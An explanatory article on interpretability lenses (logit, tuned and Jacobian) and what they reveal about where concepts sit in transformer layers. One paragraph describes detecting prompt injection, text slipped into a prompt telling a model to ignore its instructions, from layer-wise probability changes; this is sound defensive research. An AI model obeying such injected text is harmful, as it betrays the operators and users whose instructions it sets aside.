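# Layer-wise readout methods and where concepts are stored in transformer layers

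## What it means to say a concept is at a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Each of its layers revises a set of vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and passes them to the next layer. Layer-wise readout methods, which researchers call lenses, translate a vector from the middle of the stack of layers into a ranked list of words. This list partly shows what the model has computed by that point.

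Two lenses can give different results for the same vector. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a middle layer, shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens, which first estimates how the layers above would transform the vector, ranks "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24. We therefore need to define what it means for a concept to be at a layer before we can say which layer holds "spider".

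### From a prompt to a prediction

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar prompt: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8". To reach that answer, it has to work out something like "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An unstated step like this is an intermediate concept.

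Most language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has roughly one token per word. An embedding table then gives each token a starting vector. At this stage, the vector at "animal" encodes little beyond the word itself.

Each layer then applies two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and leaving out the normalization inside the blocks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give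 the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position while the model processes one prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a block writes into it stays there unless a later block removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

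After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, $z_w$ for token $w$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

At the position of "is", the most probable token is "8".

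According to *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the architecture does not guarantee that a middle activation can be read in the same way as the final one, even though the final activation is a sum of what the blocks wrote to the stream. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at a middle layer does not simply shift the final activation by $v$, because every later block receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. Evidence that a lens reads a middle layer correctly therefore has to come from experiments with that lens.

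### Layer and position

Attention in these models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "legs", the model has processed only "The number of legs", so at every layer the activation there would be the same if the prompt went on to ask about the animal that makes honey. The clue is "spins webs", and the model cannot use it to infer the spider at any earlier position, however many layers it has. Since the model predicts the answer at "is", attention must carry to that last position either the concept or the information needed to infer it.

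Every reading therefore has both a layer and a token position. *Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University course on interpretability, pictures the model as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A lens reads one cell. With eleven tokens and 34 layers, the grid has 374 cells, and "spider is at layer 22" is incomplete without the token position. The causal rule also explains why it might matter to give a model the same prompt twice. At the second "legs", the clue from the first copy is already available.

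Models have different numbers of layers, so Gurnee and colleagues label each layer by its depth as a percentage, from L0 to L100. In Gemma, which has 34 layers, layer 22 is about L65 and layer 26 is about L76.

### Two meanings of "stored"

People use "store" in two senses when they talk about models. A model stores the fact that spiders have eight legs in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, which are the same for every prompt and exist even when the model is idle. When people say that a model stores the concept of a spider at some layer while answering, they mean that the concept is in the activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt.

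Barez and colleagues point to evidence that MLP blocks behave somewhat like a key-value memory for facts stored in the weights. Roughly, the first matrix responds to a pattern in the incoming vector, and the second writes out associated content. Editing methods use this idea to change a stored fact by changing MLP weights.

Lenses read activations, so "spider" topping a readout at L65 does not show that the weights of that layer store any knowledge of spiders. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a much earlier block may have written the concept, possibly at the position of "webs", with attention copying it across afterwards. The weights that link spiders to the number eight may be in a later layer, and no lens will show any trace of that link until a prompt triggers it.

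### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. Lenses can show only concepts that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary.

How does a vector carry a concept? The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

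$$h \approx \sum_i a_i c_i,$$

where each $c_i$ is the direction of one concept and $a_i$ is the strength with which it is present. Only a few of the strengths differ from zero at any one time. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the word "Paris" as an example: its vector might combine directions for France, capital cities and art, and would hardly include baseball. Under this assumption, adding more of a direction strengthens the concept, and the inner product of the activation with the direction measures roughly how much of it is there. The measurement is rough because models seem to represent far more concepts than the vector has entries. The directions cannot then all be at right angles, and each reading picks up a little of its neighbors.

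The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts are directions, and a strong form, that all or nearly all are. The weak form has good support. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a model's activations, and researchers can change the model's behavior by adding single directions to those activations. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

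Mackey and colleagues show the difference in a very small network, which they trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a short list of mostly zero inputs. The network placed the numbers on two circles and gave the list items straight directions. They then split each activation into a part along the tangent space, the directions in which it could move and still resemble activations the network produces, and a part at right angles to that space. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list almost perfectly, because a point on a straight ray from the origin lies along its own tangent. It reduced the addition to chance, because a point on a circle around the origin lies at right angles to its tangent. A lens gives each token a single direction, so it is better suited to concepts stored along straight directions.

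### Coordinates and ranks

Even if concepts are directions, the same concept may have different directions at different layers. For example, in a residual stream with only two entries, "spider" might be $(1,0)$ and "ant" $(0,1)$ at a middle layer, while at the last layer "spider" is $(0,-1)$ and "ant" is $(1,0)$. The layers between have rotated the space by a quarter turn. They can do this by addition alone; for "spider", they add $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$ to get $(0,-1)$. If we read the middle activation $(1,0)$ with the last layer's directions, "spider" scores 0 and "ant" scores 1, so the readout gives the wrong animal. If we rotate the activation first, "spider" scores 1 and "ant" scores 0.

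Real changes between layers may not be clean rotations, but the same problem arises. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes the logit lens's failures in early layers to activations that the model has not yet rotated into output coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general algebra. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, so that an activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, then a direction $v$ added to an activation becomes $Av$. A direction $w$ used to read an activation, by taking $w^\top h$, must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. Vectors with the same number of dimensions at two layers are therefore not automatically comparable, and carrying a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map. Lenses differ largely in which map they use.

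Once a lens has carried an activation to a vector $m$ in the last layer's coordinates, it finishes with the model's own output step. In models with the common root-mean-square normalization, the score of token $w$ is

$$z_w = \frac{u_w^\top \Gamma m}{r(m)},$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $\Gamma$ is a learned scaling of each entry, and $r(m)$ is the overall size of $m$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives this form for the Jacobian lens. All tokens share the divisor $r(m)$, so it cannot affect their order. It does affect the probabilities. Two tokens with scores 4 and 2 differ in probability by a factor of about 7.4; halve both scores and the factor falls to 2.7, with the same token still ahead. This is one reason for reporting ranks. Ranks have a cost too, since some token always comes first, even when the activation holds nothing the lens can read, and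 a concept can drop down the list merely because others have grown stronger.

### Decodable, used, verbalizable

"The concept is at this layer" can mean three things. The concept is decodable if some method can read it out of the layer's activations. It is used if the model's later computation depends on it. It is verbalizable if the model could report it in words when asked.

Whether a concept can be decoded from a layer depends on the readout method as well as on the activation, and a model may not use a concept that can be decoded. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials on which a model had chosen the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on the final layer's activations recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times chance.

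To show that a model uses a concept at a layer, a researcher has to intervene on the activations there. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer to the legs question from "8" to "6". A null result is harder to interpret, because the method may not have worked or the model may hold the same information in a second place that the intervention didn't change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested its method by pushing activations toward a different answer at the position where the model gives its answer. None of 400 answers changed, so the paper drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

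That second possibility probably explains the clearest case in which the three properties do not occur together. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language, and attached different tasks to them. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens readouts at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" component for "French" at the token positions of the question. When the task was to name the language, the model's answer changed to French. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still produced fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages in various languages. The component was decodable throughout, and the model used it to report the language and look up related facts, but not to write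 the next sentence. Continuing a Spanish text requires some information about its language, so the model must also represent the language in a form that the swap did not affect. A claim that a model "uses" a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the component and the task.

The same researchers found an opposite case, in which the model used information that the lens did not show. They gave the model text with line breaks at a fixed width and had it continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains, yet the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks in the continuation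 task. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information, even one it could report on request.

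## How the logit lens and the tuned lens read a layer

The simplest lens treats a middle activation as if it were the last one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this method in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens, a logit being a token's score before the softmax. The lens applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to the activation at layer $\ell$:

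$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

It needs no training and works on any model whose weights are available. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make explicit what it leaves out. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the last activation of a model with $L$ layers is

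$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}),$$

where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. Its readout is therefore the prediction the model would make if all the layers above $\ell$ added nothing. At the last layer the sum is empty and the readout equals the model's output. The further down the stack one reads, the more updates are missing.

### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

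The original post used the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 entries in each activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its input text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", a lower layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", the top token was initially "million" and finally a comma, but the abstract has "billion". Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and layers after those gave better guesses. By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually near the top of the ranking.

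The readouts almost never resembled the input. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurred twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, so it must have kept some record of the word, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. When nostalgebraist tracked the rank of each input token at its own position, many stayed in the hundreds or low thousands, much closer to the top than a random ordering of 50,000 tokens would put them. The first "plasma" was especially well preserved. Someone who looks only at the top few tokens would miss this. According to the post, activations probably contain information that no ranking of tokens can show.

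The method would fail if the layers rotated the vectors, as in the earlier example of the spider and the ant. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 tends to keep the same coordinates. With residual connections, a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so a direction keeps its meaning unless the model learns to change it. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors many small changes over one large change. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas two changes of size ½ add only ¼ + ¼ = ½.

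This reasoning is most convincing near the top of the stack, where few updates remain. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the last layers also have to leave the vector in the coordinates that $W_U$ reads. The reasoning explains less about the lower layers. If the vector changed gradually from input to output, the lowest layers should resemble the input, but in GPT-2 that resemblance mostly vanished after the first layer. The post doesn't explain why.

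### Where the logit lens fails

On some models, the logit lens produces almost no useful predictions until the late layers. For EleutherAI's open model GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried to fix the method for the GPT-Neo family, with partial success, by keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers between it and the one being read. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. OPT 125M is the only OPT model that Belrose and colleagues name as a failure, though later summaries sometimes say that the logit lens fails on OPT as a whole.

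An input token at the top of the list may correctly reflect what the vector contains, but it is not a prediction, and the readout does not distinguish the two. Logit lens results still vary among recent models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers repeatedly, and prompts each to think of a sport without naming it. In Huginn-0125, the logit lens ranks the right word first, but with low probability. In another model, it gives punctuation fragments with probabilities of about 0.001, while the Jacobian lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54 at the same activation.

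The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens and against others. Belrose and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows, in bits, as $q$ becomes a worse substitute for $p$. They averaged the probability of each token over a large body of text, once for the model's output and once for the lens. If the lens merely made random errors, these would tend to cancel and the two averages would be close. In GPT-Neo 2.7B they differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest models that they compared in another family, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits.

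A bias this large makes it risky to treat successive readouts as a belief that the model updates as it gathers evidence. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational forecaster's beliefs will move, but tokens whose probability the lens underestimates in the middle layers will rise by the final layer, whatever the prompt. A token's probability may therefore rise between two layers because the lens's error changed.

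Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the logit lens strongly underrates common tokens in early layers, where its top token usually came from outside the thousand most frequent. Their explanation is that tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top thousand, so a lens that fails to decode the activation will mostly pick one of them.

### How the tuned lens corrects the reading

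Belrose and colleagues added two corrections. The first deals with the missing updates. The logit lens sets these to zero, which would do little harm if they averaged out to zero over many prompts, but a model may add much the same vector every time. A learned constant $b_\ell$, added to the activation, can make up for that vector.

The second correction is a matrix, and the reason for it was a pattern in the covariance of activations. A covariance matrix records, for every pair of entries in the vector, how strongly the two vary together across many tokens. The researchers computed one such matrix $C_\ell$ for each layer of Pythia 12B and compared layers by

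$$\frac{\langle C_i, C_j\rangle_F}{\lVert C_i\rVert_F\,\lVert C_j\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle C_i, C_j\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert C\rVert_F$ is the square root of $\langle C, C\rangle_F$. The result is 1 if the activations at the two layers spread out in the same pattern, and 0 if they vary along entirely separate directions. Two outlier entries with enormous variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses.

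This covariance drift is indirect evidence about concepts, because it would also occur if every concept kept its direction and only the strengths changed from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) in fact find that a single neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The drift does show that the output step receives vectors distributed differently from those it normally handles.

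With both corrections, the tuned lens is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

A matrix multiplication followed by an added constant is an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ the translator for layer $\ell$. According to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of their software, it is needed because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. For the quarter turn that carried "spider" from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$ in the earlier example, the right translator is

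$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a real translator for the GPT-2 model above, $A_\ell$ would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, whereas a new unembedding for one layer would need about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and often gave worse predictions.

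Training leaves the language model itself unchanged. The model reads ordinary text, and at each token the procedure records the activation $h_\ell$ and the model's final distribution $p_{\mathrm{final}}$. It then adjusts the translator to reduce the average divergence between that distribution and the tuned lens's own:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

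The translators are trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes, so training needs no labeled data. Each translator starts as the identity ($A_\ell = I$, $b_\ell = 0$), so before training the tuned lens gives the same readouts as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. Where they could, they used text held out from the language model's own training. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

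### What the tuned lens improved

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its bias was much lower. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses layer by layer in a 12-layer model, using how often the top token in the readout was the actual next token over 204,800 tokens of text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
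|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens's gain over the logit lens is largest around the middle layers and disappears at the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct. In this model, at least, the predictions from both lenses generally improve slowly in the lower layers and quickly in the upper ones.

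A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well at neighboring layers. Its performance dropped more where the layers' covariances were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), which supports the idea that covariance drift measures something relevant to reading. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with an increase in loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte.

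The tuned lens could still predict well by using features that the model itself ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens. They removed each one by replacing its component of the activations with the average value, then ran the rest of the model. Directions with a large effect on the lens also had a large effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relies on directions that the model uses. The test does not show whether a readout's top token is a good name for what such a direction represents at that layer.

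One proposed application was detecting prompt injection, an attack in which text slipped into a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. The researchers recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and trained an outlier detector on normal prompts only. The detector separated attacked from normal prompts perfectly on five of nine tasks when it used the tuned lens, but on only one of those five when it used the logit lens. However, a simpler method that used no lens and measured how unusual the middle-layer activations were was also perfect on all five. The experiment shows that the tuned lens preserves the relevant information better than the logit lens, but not that detection requires a lens.

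### What the training objective rewards

The tuned lens shows how well an affine map can predict the model's final output from a layer, not what the layer represents. In the earlier prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, suppose that the activation at "is" represents a spider at some middle layer, and that the final output gives "8" a probability close to 1. If a readout put 90% on "spider" and 5% on "8", the training loss would be $-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits. If it put 90% on "8", the loss would be about 0.15 bits. Training thus penalizes a readout that puts most of its probability on the intermediate concept, even if that readout describes the activation correctly.

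The same translator has to work for every text, so it cannot memorize the answer to each question. It can learn which outputs tend to follow from which patterns in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues found that tuned lens readouts tend to skip intermediate concepts. Belrose and colleagues had a good reason to train the translator to match the model's output. A probe trained on correct answers may learn to solve the task itself, whereas training a probe to match the model's output does not reward it for learning more than the model has. This helps researchers avoid crediting the model with knowledge that belongs to the probe, but the tuned lens can still give the answer at a layer where the model has so far computed only the clues.

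Barez and colleagues group the logit lens with the tuned lens as methods that mainly estimate the next token. The logit lens does this because of how it reads the vector, since it isn't trained to match the answer. An intermediate concept can rank first in its readout whenever the layer already represents that concept along the concept's output direction, as happened with "spider" after layer 26 in Gemma.

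The objective has a second effect in the lowest layers. If an activation contained nothing that an affine map could use to predict the output, the best tuned lens would always give the model's average output distribution, with words like "the" at the top, because that minimizes the average divergence. Something close to this seems to happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the model the matrix $A_\ell$ was practically the identity, and that removing $b_\ell$ almost eliminated the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

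Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. They conclude that the model begins with a statistical guess and then refines it. To check whether the tuned lens itself produced this pattern, they trained a new one in which "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" still came first in the early layers in a large majority of cases. They add that an artifact of training should appear at every layer, but common words dominate only in the early ones.

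Neither argument rules out the constant $b_\ell$ as an explanation. A $b_\ell$ that raises other common words may also raise "the" if their rows in the unembedding are similar. And the same training would produce a near-constant readout only where the activations offer little evidence about the output, as in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues are probably right that early activations offer little such evidence. Whether the model itself predicts "the" at that point is a separate question, and removing $b_\ell$ in their four models would test it directly.

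### Which of the two researchers use now

The logit lens dates from 2020 and the tuned lens from 2023, and both remain in use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trains tuned lenses with the 2023 recipe and its original settings. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) relies on the logit lens. As a check, it also uses the tuned lens, which made no significant difference on 100 held-out prompts.

The tuned lens's extra training sometimes makes it less useful than the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses both lenses to choose the layer where steering (adding a direction to the activations) will change the output most. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the best layer or came close to it for four of five types of task, and the tuned lens did so for one. For analogies, the tuned lens chose a layer only three below the best one, but steering there had 8% of the effect it had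 at the best layer. According to the paper, this is because steering works through the same output directions that the logit lens measures. On a Qwen model, the tuned lens did better, scoring 0.576 for detecting geographical concepts at a late layer, compared with 0.002 for the logit lens.

*LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to vectors that represent parts of an image, in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the vectors interpretable in one combination and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. In the combination where the logit lens worked best, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

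Recent work often uses the Jacobian lens instead to read intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who search fine-tuned models for hidden behaviors, compare the logit lens with the Jacobian lens and a refinement of the Jacobian lens. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) describes a family of related variants. The logit lens remains the usual baseline, and Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the Jacobian lens, still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in the layers where it works. In their experience, the tuned lens has added no useful signal to the other two.

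## How the Jacobian lens reads a layer

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, dates from July 2026 and reads a layer using the layers above it. Gurnee and colleagues measure how these upper layers respond to small changes in an activation and average the responses over a large sample of ordinary text. They then use the average to map an activation to the last layer, where the model's own output step turns it into a ranked list of tokens. By contrast, the logit lens ignores the upper layers, and the tuned lens learns to predict their output.

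### Following a small change through the layers

Suppose we run a model on a prompt, pause it at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, add a very small vector $\delta$ to the activation there, and let the model continue. The final-layer activation at position $t$ will change. The activations at later positions may change too, because attention lets them draw on position $t$. Earlier positions stay the same. If $\delta$ is small enough, doubling it doubles every change, so a matrix can describe the effect on any position $t' \ge t$:

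$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final activation per unit change in entry $j$ of the middle activation. It is a first-order description, so it omits effects that grow with the square of $\delta$ or faster.

Differentiating the earlier formula for $h_L$, in which $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, shows what the logit lens leaves out. At the same position,

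$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the change that passes through the residual stream unmodified, which is the only part the logit lens keeps. The sum describes how the later layers respond to the change. For a later position $t' > t$ there is no identity term, because each position has its own residual stream and the change can reach $t'$ only through attention.

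### Why the lens averages over contexts

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two kinds of effect. In the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" in the activation should make "8" more likely, because the question is about legs. If the prompt asked for the animal's name, the same change should make the word "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues want to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word from the use that one context makes of the concept. They therefore average the Jacobian over source positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and over 1,000 passages of text similar to the model's training data:

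$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Few passages are about how many legs a spider has, so the effect on "8" should contribute little to the average. Effects that point towards different words in different contexts should partly cancel. The effect on "spider" should remain, since it can recur wherever a text goes on to mention the animal. This is a reason to expect averaging to work, but mathematical analysis has so far supported it only under idealized assumptions.

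The average includes later positions because a model may represent a concept well before it has reason to output it. In the legs prompt, the word after "webs" is "is". A lens based only on the next token would mainly show how the activation at "webs" makes "is" likely, and might miss a concept that matters several words later.

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual output step:

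$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

On average across contexts, such an activation tends to make the model say the words near the top of this list, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, describes such a word as something the model "could talk about, if asked". *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognize dangerous requests, likewise warns against treating the readout as a prediction of the next token. The probabilities in the readout are therefore a convenient way to rank tokens, not the model's probabilities for anything in particular.

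### Earlier maps for single relations

Researchers had used averaged Jacobians on language models before, for a narrower purpose. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. They took the activation $s$ at the last token of the subject's name and asked whether one affine map could carry it to the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. For each relation they used

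$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b,$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples of that relation, $b$ is a constant estimated from the same examples, and $\beta$ is a number greater than 1. They needed $\beta$ because $W$ on its own underestimated how far the output moves.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in the open model GPT-J, on facts the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the relation's linear map gave the same answer as the full model for a majority of subjects. The maps did badly on other relations, such as the chief executive of a company, even though the model answered correctly. The layers above the subject are evidently close to linear for some relations but not for others. Hernandez and colleagues also built an "attribute lens", which applies one relation's map at every layer to show when the relevant fact is available in the model,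 including some cases where the model never outputs it.

The J-lens applies the same first-order approximation, but averages over general text and later positions instead of examples of one relation. So from an activation representing a spider, a map for "has this many legs" should produce "eight", while the J-lens is meant to produce "spider".

The J-lens also has no $\beta$ and no $b$. Leaving out $\beta$ makes no difference because the final normalization removes any overall scale, but a full linear approximation of the upper layers includes a constant, and without it $J_\ell h_\ell$ need not resemble the activation that the model produces at the last layer. An advantage of omitting the constant is that the lens cannot get its readout from an offset that is the same for every prompt, as the tuned lens largely does in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The constant also seems unnecessary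 for some purposes. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) used the mean Jacobian alone on GPT-J and Llama-7b, and for relations between word forms it worked nearly as well as the version with a constant.

### One activation, three readouts

A small example shows how three maps can turn one activation into three different words. Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three entries and whose vocabulary is "spider", "eight" and "web", in that order. Let $W_U$ be the identity, so that each entry of the last activation is the score of one word, and ignore normalization. The activation at a middle layer is

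$$h = (0.1,\; 0.1,\; 0.9).$$

The logit lens treats these numbers as the final scores. The third is the largest, so the lens outputs "web", with a probability of 0.53.

Now suppose that the layers above usually turn the third entry into something else. In nine contexts out of ten, a small push along the third entry raises the final score of "spider" by the same amount. In the tenth, where the text happens to ask about legs, it raises "eight". The average effect is then 0.9 on "spider" and 0.1 on "eight", which gives the third column of $J$. If the first entry always ends up as "web" and the second stays as "eight", the whole matrix is

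$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.9\\ 0 & 1 & 0.1\\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (0.81,\; 0.19,\; 0.10).$$

The J-lens reads "spider", with a probability of 0.49.

Finally, suppose someone fits a map only on texts where this activation comes just before the answer "eight". The best map sends the third entry directly to "eight", so its third column is $(0, 1, 0)$. Applying it to the activation gives $(0,\; 1.0,\; 0.1)$, and the readout is "eight", with a probability of 0.56.

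| Map to the last layer | Scores | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.53** |
| Average effect over contexts (J-lens) | (0.81, 0.19, 0.10) | **0.49** | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Fitted to the answer | (0, 1.0, 0.1) | 0.21 | **0.56** | 0.23 |

The third map exaggerates the tuned lens's tendency to skip intermediate concepts. A real tuned lens is fitted to all kinds of text, so it could not map every representation of a spider to "eight". A Jacobian averaged only over questions about legs would give much the same column as the third map, so the choice of contexts matters as well as the use of derivatives.

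The example is idealized. We chose $J$ so that "spider" would win, but in a real model the average might favor a related word or nothing recognizable. Real activations also have thousands of entries, and no single entry stands for a spider.

### Computing the matrix

A backward pass, the standard way to compute derivatives when training neural networks, gives the derivative of a single number with respect to every entry of every earlier activation. To fit the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues sum entry $i$ of the final activation over all positions in a passage and run a backward pass from that sum. Averaging the resulting derivatives over source positions gives row $i$ of the matrix for every layer at once. They repeat this for every entry, then average the matrices across 128-token passages.

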